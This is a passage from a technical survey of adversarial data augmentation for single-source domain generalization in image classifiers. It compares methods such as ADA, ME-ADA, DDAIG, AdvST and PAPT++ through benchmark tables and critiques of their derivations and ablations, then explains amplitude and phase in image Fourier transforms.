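The theorem covers only a mild version of ADA because it requires $\gamma>L$. If there are ten classes and every weight vector has length $w$, then $L=20w^2$, so $\gamma=1$ satisfies this only if $w$ is below about 0.22. At $\gamma=10^{-6}$, the lowest value in the ensemble, $w$ would have to be below about 0.0002, which is unlikely for any useful classifier.

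### Digits and street scenes

Volpi and colleagues used a small convolutional network for the single-source digit test. These are its accuracies with $\gamma=1$ and four rounds.

| Test set | ERM | ADA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3 | 33.5 | +5.2 |
| MNIST-M | 54.8 | 58.4 | +3.6 |
| SYN | 40.6 | 44.1 | +3.5 |
| USPS | 78.9 | 76.8 | −2.1 |

The standard deviations are between 1 and 3 points, so the loss on USPS could be noise, but accuracy on USPS was also below the ERM baseline after one, two and three rounds. Volpi and colleagues suspect a trade-off in which preparing for the worst case makes the network less suited to USPS, which closely resembles MNIST. On the other three datasets, one round at this setting added at most 1.2 points, and most of the gain came from the later rounds.

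Their second experiment used SYNTHIA, a dataset of computer-generated street scenes, and the task was to assign every pixel to a class such as road or building. They measured performance by mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. They trained each network on 900 images of one location in one condition, then ran ten tests on the two other locations, each at dawn, in fog, at night, in spring and in winter.

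With the highway as the source, ADA improved on ERM in all 50 tests. The average gain ranged from 3.5 points for the network trained on winter images to 8.6 for the one trained on night images. Volpi and colleagues attribute the night result to the baseline's strong bias towards dark scenes.

The results were less uniform with a New York-like city as the source. ADA still raised the average by more than 3 points when trained on dawn, fog or night images, but with spring images it did worse than ERM in nine of the ten tests, and the average fell from 20.2 to 17.9. ERM transferred better from these spring images than from any other condition in either location, which fits the trade-off on USPS. That can't be the whole explanation, because ERM did nearly as well when trained on the city at dawn, averaging 19.3, and ADA still added 3.8 points.

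Qiao and colleagues repeated three of the highway experiments with the same type of network and the same number of images.

| Highway source | Original ERM | Original ADA gain | Rerun ERM | Rerun ADA gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn | 16.3 | +6.1 | 18.7 | +1.0 |
| Fog | 15.0 | +4.7 | 27.2 | +1.4 |
| Spring | 16.0 | +7.3 | 35.0 | +1.8 |

The rerun's spring baseline is more than twice the original one, and ADA's gain is only a quarter as large. This suggests that the original networks had not trained for long enough, and that ADA was partly compensating for this. ADA is still ahead in all three averages of the rerun, but by less than 2 points.

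### Pushing the images further from the source

Qiao and colleagues argue that ADA's penalty keeps the new images too close to the source, because it severely limits how far their features can move. Their own method, M-ADA, adds a reward for images that look unlike the source. It trains a Wasserstein autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it, on the source images. Such a network reconstructs familiar images well and strange ones badly. The reconstruction error can therefore serve as a measure of strangeness, and gradient ascent maximizes

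$$\ell(\theta;(x,y_0))-\alpha\,\tfrac12\|g(x)-g(x_0)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-V(x)\|_2^2$$

where $V(x)$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. The reward pushes the image away from the source in pixels, while the penalty pulls it back in features. The reward more than doubled the measured distance between the source and the new images, from 0.032 to 0.078.

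M-ADA also changes how the network trains on the new images, using a form of meta-learning. Each update begins with a trial training step on the source. M-ADA measures the loss of the resulting weights on each set of augmented images, then adjusts the original weights to reduce the source loss and these losses together. This favors weights from which a training step on the source also lowers the loss on the augmented sets.

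On digits, M-ADA averaged 59.5%, ADA 54.6% and ERM 49.3%. Most of the gain over ADA came from the autoencoder, since accuracy fell to 55.4% when the reconstruction term was removed and to 58.6% when meta-learning was removed. Meta-learning seems to matter more on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. At the strongest level of corruption, ERM scored 56.2%, ADA 58.3% and M-ADA 65.6%, and M-ADA without the reconstruction term still scored 61.9%. The gains over ADA on street scenes were smaller, between 0.5 and 2.7 points. M-ADA also requires extra computation because it has to pre-train the autoencoder, as the survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) points out, and retrain it whenever a new set of augmented images arrives.

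Two of the same researchers then found a cheaper way to get harder images. In ME-ADA, the method of Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*, the ascent objective gains one term, $\beta h(x)$, where

$$h(x)=-\sum_i p_i(x)\log p_i(x)$$

is the entropy of the network's prediction. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally probable, so the new term moves images towards the boundaries between classes. In the logistic example, ADA moved the feature from 1 to 0.85. Adding the entropy term with $\beta=10$, the weight that Zhao and colleagues used for digits, moves it to about 0.36. That is more than four times as far, and still on the correct side of zero.

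Zhao and colleagues derive the term from the information bottleneck principle, which holds that a network should discard whatever in the input does not help predict the label. The hardest images would then be the ones that the network compresses badly, which means that its features $Z$ retain much information about the input $X$. This mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, is too hard to compute, so the derivation replaces it with a lower bound:

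$$I(X;Z)\;\ge\;I(X;\hat Y)=H(\hat Y)-H(\hat Y\mid X)=H(\hat Y)$$

Here $\hat Y$ is the predicted label and $H$ is entropy. The last equality holds because a fixed network assigns one label to each image, so $H(\hat Y\mid X)=0$. The method estimates $H(\hat Y)$ by averaging $h(x)$ over the images.

That last step is inconsistent with the one before it. The average of $h(x)$ uses the predicted probabilities instead of a single predicted label, so it is exactly $H(\hat Y\mid X)$, which the bound subtracts. If a network gave all ten digits a probability of 0.1 on every image, the average of $h(x)$ would be as large as possible, but the predictions would carry no information about the images. The derivation therefore doesn't justify the term. A simpler reason for including it is that images near a class boundary are hard for the current network.

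On digits, Zhao and colleagues' term raised accuracy from ADA's 35.7 to 42.0 on SVHN, from 58.7 to 64.0 on MNIST-M and from 47.2 to 49.8 on SYN, but lowered it from 80.4 to 79.1 on USPS. On PACS, with three source domains and an older network (AlexNet), average accuracy was 68.7 for pooled training, 69.9 for ADA and 72.2 for ME-ADA. The largest gain over pooled training was on sketches, from 56.6 to 63.0.

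ME-ADA also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, from ADA's 75.1 to 80.5, averaged over four types of network. Most of the improvement over ERM was on corruptions with high spatial frequencies. Accuracy rose by as much as 25% on images with added noise or glass blur, but fell slightly on images with altered fog, brightness or contrast, which affect large areas of an image. Training on worst-case images may therefore prepare a network better for grain and noise than for changes in lighting or weather.

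### A learning rate set by Lyapunov exponents

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization*, leave the images alone and change the optimizer. Their starting point is that a small disturbance to a network's weights can grow or die out as training goes on. The Lyapunov exponent is its average rate of growth per training step, on a logarithmic scale. If $\delta\theta_t$ is the disturbance after $t$ steps, $\eta_t$ the learning rate and $H_t$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, then

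$$\delta\theta_{t+1}\approx(I-\eta_tH_t)\,\delta\theta_t,\qquad \mathrm{LE}=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\ln\frac{\|\delta\theta_t\|}{\|\delta\theta_0\|}$$

A positive exponent means training is unstable, and a strongly negative one means the weights settle quickly. Zhang and colleagues aim for an exponent just below zero, at what they call the edge of chaos, where they expect the network to explore more sets of weights and find features that generalize. Their rule multiplies the learning rate by $e^{-\beta\Delta\mathrm{LE}}$ whenever the exponent rises by $\Delta\mathrm{LE}$ and otherwise leaves the rate unchanged, so the rate never increases.

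They added the rule to three augmentation methods and trained on one PACS or Office-Home domain at a time. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) describes the third method, AdvST, as turning standard augmentations into learnable transformations.

| Method | PACS | PACS with rule | Office-Home | Office-Home with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | 61.6 | 62.1 | 44.8 | 49.9 |
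| ME-ADA | 60.2 | 62.5 | 45.4 | 52.4 |
| AdvST | 67.1 | 69.5 | 52.6 | 54.4 |

The paper's headline result on PACS is 69.5, from AdvST with the rule, compared with 57.8 for ERM. Most of that lead comes from AdvST. The rule's half-point gain for ADA on PACS is too small to count, because the paper reports ADA's accuracy without the rule as 61.1 in one table and 61.6 in another. For one of the four domains, the tables give 43.7 and 60.4. The rule's gains on Office-Home are much larger. The rule also helps more when data are scarce. With a tenth of the PACS training images, it raised AdvST's accuracy from 49.3 to 58.7.

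ME-ADA is no better than ADA on PACS in this table, so the entropy term's advantage on digits did not carry over.

Zhang and colleagues also show that the exponent stays closer to zero with their rule than without it, and they take this as evidence for the edge of chaos. However, lowering the learning rate has the same effect. For a single weight and a loss with second derivative 1, each step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies a disturbance by $1-\eta$, so the exponent is $-0.69$ at a learning rate of 0.5 and $-0.05$ at 0.05. Their main comparison is with four standard optimizers. A comparison with a schedule that lowers the learning rate by the same amount without computing the exponent would better test whether computing the exponent helps.

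### A distance measured by the network in training

ADA relies on feature distance to keep the labels accurate, but the features come from the network it is meant to correct. Suppose a network has learned to recognize digits partly by stroke thickness, which is style. Thickening a stroke will then move the features a long way, and ADA will penalize this as if it were a change of content. If the network has no feature for the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8, closing the gap will add no penalty, although it changes the digit.

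The missing feature is probably the less serious problem. The loss depends on the image only through its features, so closing a gap that the features do not capture cannot raise the loss, and gradient ascent does not push the image in that direction.

Reliance on style is harder to dismiss, because the penalty has little influence on the direction of the change. At the original image the gradient of the penalty is zero, so the first ascent step follows the label gradient. The approximate solution $\delta=\nabla_z\ell/\gamma$ also points along the gradient of the loss, and $\gamma$ only sets its length. ADA therefore shares the weakness of label-gradient perturbation. It changes whatever the classifier relies on, content as well as style, and the distance does not distinguish between them.

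The infinite penalty on changing the label does not preserve the image's content either, because ADA satisfies this condition by copying the old label onto the new image, whatever the image now shows. In the logistic example, lowering $\gamma$ from 2 to 0.1 moves the worst-case feature from 0.85 to about $-9$, deep inside the other class, but its label is still $+1$.

The experiments suggest that the feature distance has little effect on digit accuracy. Volpi and colleagues varied $\gamma$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^4$. After four rounds, the two extreme settings scored 32.8 and 34.0 on SVHN, 58.8 and 57.9 on MNIST-M, and the same on SYN. They welcome this stability because nobody can tune $\gamma$ without target data. But if changing the distance penalty ten-billion-fold has no clear effect, the distance is probably not what makes the method work. At $\gamma=10^4$, the true worst-case image should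 have almost the same features as the original, yet accuracy on SVHN was still 5.7 points above ERM. Either the 15 ascent steps did not come close to the worst case, or much of the gain does not depend on moving the features far.

Similarly, removing M-ADA's feature penalty while keeping the autoencoder lowered its average only slightly, from 59.5 to 58.7, even though the penalty is supposed to preserve the labels. The evidence for feature distance is a comparison by Volpi and colleagues in which it beat pixel distance on unseen digits. They used one round and $\gamma=10^4$ for both, and at that setting ADA gained less than 2 points over ERM on every test set. The same $\gamma$ also allows different amounts of change in the two spaces, because the distances have different scales. A fair test would have tuned $\gamma$ separately for each.

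Worst-case training is still in use. For example, *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) optimizes against the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball around the source. In *PAPT++*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe choosing the ball, or any other set of allowed distributions, as a key difficulty, because covering useful shifts can conflict with keeping the labels correct.

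Their solution is to use a different model to define the set. They take a diffusion model pretrained to generate images from text and adjust it to produce images on which the current classifier has a high loss. Without a further constraint, they warn, this search can yield images full of artefacts or distorted textures. They therefore first generate a varied set of reference images for each class, then penalize the diffusion model for losing its ability to reconstruct them. The method no longer relies on the classifier to determine which changes preserve the label, but it does depend on outside data, because a diffusion model trained on a very large collection of captioned images has probably already learned from sketches and paintings.

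## Learned transformations in place of pixel gradients

CrossGrad and ADA both change an image by following a gradient in pixel space. Zhou and colleagues, who built Digits-DG, argue that these changes are too small and simple to turn one style into another. When they plotted CrossGrad's perturbations, they saw something like salt-and-pepper noise, with no meaningful pattern. They attribute this to the technique's origin in adversarial attacks. Turning a photograph of an animal into a sketch requires coordinated changes across the whole image, such as removing colour, flattening the fur and darkening the outlines. A pixel gradient gives each pixel its own direction of change, with no constraint that the changes together produce a sketch.

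Later methods keep the adversarial goal but don't optimize the pixels directly. Some train a network that redraws the image, some tune the strengths of ordinary augmentations such as rotation, and some tune a text-to-image generator or its prompts.

### A network that redraws the image

The first answer by Zhou and colleagues, DDAIG, adds a third network to CrossGrad's label and domain classifiers. This network, $T_\theta$, takes an image and outputs a change of the same size:

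$$x'=x+\lambda T_\theta(x)$$

Every output of $T_\theta$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, so $\lambda$, usually between 0.1 and 0.7, caps the change to each pixel. With $J_l$ and $J_d$ again standing for the losses of the label and domain classifiers, $T_\theta$ learns by

$$\min_\theta\; J_l(x',y)-J_d(x',d)$$

The redrawn image should therefore fool the domain classifier while the label classifier still classifies it correctly. The label classifier trains on original and redrawn images with equal weight, and the domain classifier trains on originals only. Because one set of weights $\theta$ is shared across all training images, $T_\theta$ cannot fit a separate noise pattern to each and has to learn something more like a rule. For one elephant image in PACS, $T_\theta$ added green and pink to the background and strengthened the texture of the body.

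Only the label classifier's loss and the cap on pixel changes keep the label correct. Lowering that loss is nearly the reverse of ADA, which searches for images that the label classifier gets wrong. But an image can be easy to classify for the wrong reason. If the classifier recognizes horses partly by grass, greener grass lowers $J_l$, and $T_\theta$ will tend to add it unless the green also reveals the domain.

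The domain term pushes an image towards each of the other source domains in proportion to that domain's probability, as CrossGrad's domain gradient does. If the classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.5 for photo, 0.4 for cartoon and 0.1 for sketch, the push towards cartoon is four times as strong as the push towards sketch, and it grows as the image becomes more like a cartoon. Zhou and colleagues are therefore not quite right when they argue that the term raises the scores of all the other domains equally and so does not simply push an image into one of them. A plot of the features on PACS does show the redrawn images in the gaps between the source domains, but a two-dimensional projection is weak evidence of where they lie.

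| Method | Digits-DG | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.7 | 79.5 | 64.7 |
| CrossGrad | 75.8 | 80.7 | 64.4 |
| DDAIG | 77.6 | 83.1 | 65.5 |

The Digits-DG figure somewhat overstates the method's performance. It matches the average obtained by choosing the best $\lambda$ separately for each target domain, which requires target images. With any single $\lambda$, the average is between 76.6 and 76.8, which cuts the lead over CrossGrad from 1.8 points to about one.

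None of the experiments isolates the effect of adversarial training. Zhou and colleagues compared training on the original images alone (73.7 on Digits-DG), on redrawn images alone (72.9) and on both (77.6), so the redrawn images help only when added to the originals. But a network trained without the domain term, or one with random weights, would also produce additional images. The comparison with CrossGrad helps show the effect of replacing the gradient step with a network, but it doesn't show that fooling a domain classifier is necessary, because both methods try to do that.

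Zhou and colleagues also trained on MNIST-M, SVHN and SYN and tested on rotated MNIST digits, although the source domains contain no comparable rotation. At 50 degrees, CrossGrad scored 30.1% and DDAIG 40.3%. DDAIG's score rose to 46.6% when the researchers put a spatial transformer, a component that can rotate and shift an image, in front of the redrawing layers. The rotation therefore came from the researchers' choice of component rather than from the data.

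### Distance from the sources

The same four researchers soon replaced the domain classifier with a distance. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Generate Novel Domains for Domain Generalization*, train a generator $G$ to produce images whose distribution is as far as possible from the sources by optimal transport, the least-work measure behind ADA's Wasserstein distance. In outline, their method, L2A-OT, solves

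$$\max_G\; D_{\mathrm{OT}}\big(P_S,P_G\big)-\lambda_1L_{\mathrm{cycle}}-\lambda_2L_{\mathrm{class}}$$

where $P_S$ and $P_G$ are the distributions of source and generated images, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance. This removes the pull towards whichever source domain is most easily confused with the image's own, because the distance rewards moving away in any direction.

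Two losses protect the label. The classification loss $L_{\mathrm{class}}$ requires a classifier to recognize the generated image, as in DDAIG. The cycle-consistency loss $L_{\mathrm{cycle}}$ requires the generator to turn the new image back into the original, so that no information is lost. Reversibility alone would be a poor safeguard, because shuffling the pixels of every image in the same fixed order is reversible but makes the images unrecognizable to people.

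L2A-OT outperformed earlier methods on four benchmarks. Still, its objective measures distance from the source domains, and a generated distribution can be far from photographs without being any closer to sketches.

### Ordinary augmentations at adversarial strengths

AdvST, which did best in the Lyapunov experiments, restricts the search to changes that people already know how to make. Zheng, Huai and Zhang (2023), in *AdvST*, start from 12 standard augmentations, including rotation, translation, scaling, contrast, changes of hue and cutting out part of the image. They chain up to three of these into a transformation $\tau$ with adjustable strengths $\omega$, such as an angle or a brightness. The objective is ADA's, with $\omega$ in place of the pixels:

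$$\min_\theta\max_\omega\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\theta;(\tau(x;\omega),y)\big)-\lambda\|g(\tau(x;\omega))-g(x)\|_2^2\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the classifier's weights, $g$ gives its features, and the expectation runs over source images and randomly chosen chains. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the strengths is

$$\nabla_\omega\ell=\Big(\frac{\partial x'}{\partial\omega}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x'}\ell$$

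so AdvST uses the same pixel gradient as ADA but keeps only the part that a change of strength can produce. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values for ADA to adjust. A chain of three augmentations has at most seven adjustable strengths. Rotating the image can change nearly all the pixels at once, and the result is still a rotated digit.

In each round, AdvST draws a chain for every source image and adjusts the chain's strengths by gradient ascent, for up to 20 steps on digits and 50 on PACS. Unlike ADA, it always starts from the source image. A few augmentations, such as reducing the number of colour levels, are not differentiable or have no strengths, so AdvST applies them without tuning.

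The feature distance is meant to keep the label correct, but the choice of augmentations probably provides most of that protection. Across the values of $\lambda$ that Zheng and colleagues tried, average accuracy fell by at most 1.9 points on digits and 1.5 on PACS. Which augmentations preserve the label depends on the task. For example, turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, and lists of standard augmentations don't include warnings about such cases.

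On the single-source digit test, AdvST averaged 80.1% accuracy, compared with ADA's 54.6%. The ablation used the version of AdvST with ME-ADA's entropy term. Its accuracy was 59.3% without the augmentations and 77.0% with them, and two extra regularizers raised it to 80.0%. The augmentations therefore account for 17.7 points of the 20.7-point gain. However, this comparison adds the augmentations and their adversarial tuning together. Running the same augmentation chains at random strengths would separate the two effects, but Zheng and colleagues do not report such a run.

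The nearest substitute is RandAug, which applies randomly chosen standard augmentations. It scored 66.4% on digits, 10.6 points below AdvST's 77.0%. This gap is at best a rough guide to the value of tuning, since the two methods also use different lists of augmentations and train differently. The gap was larger on PACS with photographs as the source, where AdvST scored 64.1% and RandAug scored 44.6%. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, the gap was only 0.8 points (27.1% against 26.3%), with real images as the source and five other domains as targets.

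Removing one augmentation at a time shows that much of the gain depends on whether the augmentations happen to match the target. Removing translation lowered average accuracy on digits the most because accuracy on SYN fell sharply, although accuracy on MNIST-M rose. Scaling mattered most for USPS, whose digits are larger than those of MNIST. Someone who knew about this size difference beforehand could have enlarged the training digits without any adversarial search.

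### Prompts and weights of an image generator

Rotating a photo or changing its hue cannot turn it into a cartoon, so *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* uses a pretrained diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step under the guidance of a text prompt. Its method, PAPT, first presented in 2025, fills in the template "a photo of a … in the style of …" with learned vectors instead of words. PAPT learns one vector per class by training on the source images. It finds the style vectors through an adversarial search that starts from a memory bank of a few styles the researchers name by hand, such as watercolour and oil painting.

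For a generated image of class $k$, let $p^c_k$ be the estimated probability of that class and $p^d_i$ the probability of the $i$th stored style. The search for a new style minimizes

$$-\log p^c_k+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p^d_i$$

with $\lambda=10$. The first term keeps the label true, and the second is meant to make the new style unlike all $N$ styles in the bank. Once PAPT has learned a style, it adds the vector to the bank and starts on the next.

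As printed, the second term rewards copying one stored style and avoiding the others, instead of the novelty it is meant to reward. The probabilities of the stored styles always sum to one, so an image cannot have a low probability for all of them. With three stored styles, an image that resembles each equally gives a sum of $-3.3$. An image assigned a 98% probability of being watercolour gives $-9.2$, which is lower and therefore better. Either the software computes something else, or PAPT's gains come from something other than this kind of novelty, perhaps just from the variety that extra prompts add.

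PAPT++, the classifier-guided method of Xu and colleagues from the previous section, is PAPT's successor. It drops the style bank and adjusts a small set of added weights $\phi$ inside the diffusion model by

$$\min_\phi\;L_{\mathrm{den}}-\lambda_{\mathrm{risk}}L_{\mathrm{risk}}$$

$L_{\mathrm{risk}}$ is the classifier's average loss on the generated images. $L_{\mathrm{den}}$, the penalty meant to keep the labels correct, is the diffusion model's error in removing noise from the 32 reference images per class. Xu and colleagues checked the labels with CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text. With both terms, CLIP assigned the intended class to 87.5% of the generated images. That share rose to 93.1% without the risk term and fell to 61.8% without the denoising term.

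This ablation properly isolates the adversarial part by setting $\lambda_{\mathrm{risk}}$ to zero, and the effect is small. Averaged over the four PACS domains as single sources, accuracy was 46.6% with source-only training, 72.7% with PAPT++ without the risk term, and 73.4% with full PAPT++. The adversarial signal thus contributed 0.8 of the 26.8-point gain, and it lowered accuracy when the source was photographs or art. On VLCS, a benchmark of four photographic datasets, it contributed 2.0 of 12.3 points, nearly all from the runs that trained on Caltech101. The ablation results include no standard deviations.

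### What a pretrained generator brings in

If the adversarial signal adds so little, most of the gain must come from the generated images. PAPT's ablation on PACS shows where that gain comes from. Each column gives the accuracy on the other three domains after training on the named domain.

| Training images | Photo | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 34.0 | 58.6 | 66.4 | 27.5 | 46.6 |
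| Plus generated images, plain prompt | 40.2 | 59.2 | 68.8 | 66.9 | 58.8 |
| Plus class vectors and hand-named styles | 55.6 | 68.9 | 71.6 | 69.4 | 66.3 |
| Plus one adversarial style | 58.7 | 69.0 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 70.2 |
| Plus further adversarial styles | 62.1 | 69.8 | 78.6 | 80.3 | 72.7 |

The adversarial styles add 6.4 points on average, about a quarter of the total gain of 26.1. The most informative result is in the sketch column, where the classifier had seen only sketches. Prompting the generator for "a photo of a dog", and likewise for the other classes, raised accuracy there by 39.4 points. Photographs are one of the three targets in that column, so the generator was supplying images from a target domain.

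In the photo column, where the source already consists of photographs, more photographs add only 6.2 points, but class vectors and hand-named styles add another 15.3. Two of the default styles are watercolour and oil painting, and one of the targets is art painting. Replacing them with other media, such as ink drawing or line art, changed the average on PACS by at most 0.6 points, so the result does not depend on naming the right medium.

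Whichever styles the researchers name, the generator was probably already trained on images in the target style, so "unseen domain" is a doubtful description of the test. By contrast, DDAIG learns its changes from the source domains, and AdvST adds only human knowledge of rotation and colour. This difference may not matter to an engineer who wants a classifier that works on sketches, but it matters a lot for the claim that searching for hard or novel styles is what makes the classifier general.

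Target style cannot fully explain the gains. TerraIncognita contains wildlife photographs from cameras at different locations, and a generator is unlikely to have learned what those particular places look like. Yet with several source locations, PAPT scored 54.3% on this dataset and ERM 46.1%. The generator may help here by supplying more pictures of the animals, against other backgrounds and from other angles.

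The results on CIFAR-10-C also suggest that extra examples matter. PAPT++ beat ERM by 14.5 points at the mildest level of corruption and by 9.6 at the most severe. This looks more like the benefit of a larger training set, because the gain should grow with severity if the method mainly taught the classifier to cope with corruption.

Retraining the generator without any sketches or paintings would show how much of the gain on PACS depends on the generator having seen the target style, but it would take a lot of compute. A control that needs less compute would give ERM and the older augmentation methods the same number of images generated from plain prompts. Neither PAPT nor PAPT++ includes that control in its main comparisons, where most competing methods train without a pretrained image generator.

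## What the amplitude and the phase of an image contain

Amplitude mix needs neither a loss gradient nor an image generator. For this method, the first of the four premises is that the phase of an image's Fourier transform represents its content and the amplitude represents its style.

### An image as a sum of waves

Take a row of four pixels with brightness 4, 2, 0 and 2. This row is the sum of a constant brightness of 2 and a cosine wave of height 2 that completes one cycle across the row. The discrete Fourier transform finds such waves. For a row of $N$ pixels $x(0),\dots,x(N-1)$, it computes one complex number for each frequency $u$, counted in cycles per row:

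$$F(u)=\sum_{h=0}^{N-1}x(h)\,e^{-2\pi i\,uh/N}$$

Since $e^{-i\theta}=\cos\theta-i\sin\theta$, the real part of $F(u)$ measures how well the row matches a cosine wave with $u$ cycles, and the imaginary part measures the match with a sine wave. For the row above, the values of $F$ are 8, 4, 0 and 4. The first is the sum of the pixels, the second measures the match with the one-cycle wave, and the third is zero because the row contains no two-cycle wave. The fourth is the complex conjugate of the second, as it is for any row of four real numbers, so it adds no information.

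Now move every pixel one place to the right, with the last one re-entering on the left. The row becomes 2, 4, 2, 0, and its transform is 8, $-4i$, 0, $4i$. The sizes of these numbers are the same as before, but $F(1)$ has turned from 4 to $-4i$. Amplitude is the size and phase is the angle:

$$A(u)=\sqrt{R(u)^2+I(u)^2},\qquad P(u)=\arctan\frac{I(u)}{R(u)}$$

where $R$ and $I$ are the real and imaginary parts of $F$. The shift left all the amplitudes alone and changed the phase of the one-cycle wave from 0 to $-90$ degrees, because one pixel is a quarter of its cycle. (Software also has to check the signs of $R$ and $I$, since a wave and its negative have the same ratio $I/R$.)

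In an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels, the waves also have a direction, so each has two frequencies. If $x(r,c)$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $r$ and column $c$, the transform is

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{r=0}^{H-1}\,\sum_{c=0}^{W-1}x(r,c)\,\exp\!\big(-2\pi i\,(ur/H+vc/W)\big)$$

For a colour image, Xu and colleagues transform the red, green and blue channels separately. The inverse transform adds the waves back together and recovers the image exactly. It can also combine the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another, which is how researchers study the two parts.

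Neither the amplitude nor the phase is purely content or purely style. Moving a dog sideways in the frame changes the phase but not the label. The average colour of an image is entirely in the amplitude, because $F(0,0)$ is the sum of the pixel values. In PACS, average colour is mostly style, but colour can also matter for the label. *Domain Generalization through Attenuation of Domain-Specific Information* (Saito and Hotta, 2025) points out that grass and pavement in street scenes have similar shapes but different colours.

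### The classic demonstrations

In *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, Oppenheim and Lim (1981) made two altered versions of an image. The version with the true amplitudes and every phase set to zero looked nothing like the original, while many of the original's features were still clear in the version with the true phases and every amplitude set to one. They also exchanged the amplitudes of two images, and each hybrid looked like the image that had supplied its phase. Piotrowski and Campbell published another well-known version of this exchange in 1982. *Phase information in the recognition of natural images* (Braun, Wichmann and Gegenfurtner, 2002) reports that people usually see a tank when the phase comes from an image of a tank and the amplitude from an image of a flower.

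The effect also occurs outside images. Oppenheim and Lim describe a recorded sentence that remained intelligible when only its phase was kept, but not when only its amplitude was kept. In crystallography, maps computed from correct phases and nearly constant amplitudes put most of the atoms in the right places.

Oppenheim and Lim's main informal explanation is that phase determines where things are in an image. A sharp edge requires waves of many frequencies to rise at the same point, which depends on their phases. Changing the phases misaligns the waves and dissolves the edge, while changing the amplitudes may sharpen or soften the edge but leaves it in place. They also review several statistical arguments for the importance of phase, and concede that none is general or fully conclusive.

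Swapping the amplitudes of two images is a less fair comparison of amplitude and phase than it looks, because the amplitudes of most natural images fall off with frequency in much the same way. Each image receives an amplitude fairly close to its own, whereas the phases of the two images have almost nothing in common. Setting all amplitudes equal to make a phase-only image is a harsher test, because no ordinary photograph has equal amplitudes at all frequencies. The outlines are still visible in the phase-only image.

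Phase can in fact contain much more than outlines. Hayes, Lim and Oppenheim (1980), in *Signal Reconstruction from Phase*, worked out conditions under which phase alone determines a signal, and similar conditions for amplitude alone. For images, phase is enough, up to an overall scale factor, if the image has a finite size and its transform has no symmetric factors. Oppenheim and Lim describe an algorithm that recovers the image in four repeated steps:

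1. Combine the known phases with a guess at the amplitudes, such as all ones, and invert the transform.
2. Set everything outside the known frame of the image to zero.
3. Transform the result, keep its amplitudes and discard its phases.
4. Put the known phases back and repeat.

After 50 rounds, a recovered image of 128 by 128 pixels looked the same as the original. The phase would then also contain the colours of a painting or the grain of a photograph, which seems to refute the idea that it contains only content.

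However, this result holds only if the transform is twice as large as the image in each direction, which leaves an empty margin for step 2 to use. Xu and colleagues use a transform of the same size as the image. Its phases contain only about half as many independent numbers as the image has pixels, so they cannot determine the image. They can be combined with any set of amplitudes, and amplitude mix depends on this. But the theorem still shows that "phase contains the content" is at most a claim about what people and networks can easily recognize, not a general fact about information.

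### Phase-only images and edge maps

Dividing each wave by its own amplitude sets that amplitude to one. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) explain in *Phase in Speech and Pictures* that this works like a filter. Fine detail has small amplitudes, so dividing by them strengthens it relative to broad areas of light and dark. A phase-only image therefore lacks its original amplitudes and is also sharpened, with strong edges and added noise.

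Xu and colleagues measured how closely phase-only images resemble edges by comparing them with the output of two standard edge detectors. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two images are proportional to each other. The phase-only images had a similarity of 0.790 to the Sobel detector's output and 0.914 to the Laplacian's. The two detectors' outputs had a similarity of 0.873 to each other, so the phase-only images were closer to the Laplacian's output than the Sobel detector's output was.

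The cosine similarities are hard to interpret without a baseline, because even unrelated images can have a high similarity if all pixel values are zero or positive. For two images of independent noise, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the similarity is about 0.75. Xu and colleagues do not report the similarity between a phase-only image and the edges of a different image. Still, there is little doubt about the resemblance itself, because the filter argument predicts it and it is visible in the pictures.

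The filter argument also implies that phase-only versions will fail when the amplitudes have sharp peaks, because dividing by the amplitudes flattens the peaks and erases whatever they represent. *Phase in Speech and Pictures* gives the example of a steady vowel, whose amplitudes peak at the resonances of the vocal tract. These peaks make the vowel an "ee" or an "ah", so the phase-only version loses the essential features of the sound. The paper proposes that phase-only versions stay recognizable if the amplitudes vary smoothly with frequency. In most photographs the amplitudes fall gently, so the division mainly strengthens edges.

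How much phase reveals also depends on the length of the signal. When the transform covers a whole spoken sentence, phase alone is enough to make out the words. But in a speech synthesizer that works on short segments, correct amplitudes with zero phase gave highly intelligible speech, while correct phases with flat amplitudes gave almost no intelligible speech. One likely reason is that a short segment already fixes roughly when a sound occurs, so phase adds less. The same should hold for small patches of an image, where each patch's amplitudes would show which textures occur and roughly where. Phase is therefore a plausible carrier of an image's content only when the transform covers the whole image.

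### Training networks on one part at a time

People's recognition of a hybrid image is indirect evidence about neural networks, but Xu and colleagues tested networks more directly on PACS. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on one domain at a time, using either the original images, phase-only images with every amplitude set to 20,000, or amplitude-only images with constant phase. They started from random weights because pretraining on ordinary photographs would have favoured the original images. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when they trained on phase-only images instead of originals.

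| Training domain | Tested on photo | Tested on art | Tested on cartoon | Tested on sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | −4.7 | +3.2 | +4.1 | +2.4 |
| Art | −5.4 | +1.3 | +6.0 | +15.9 |
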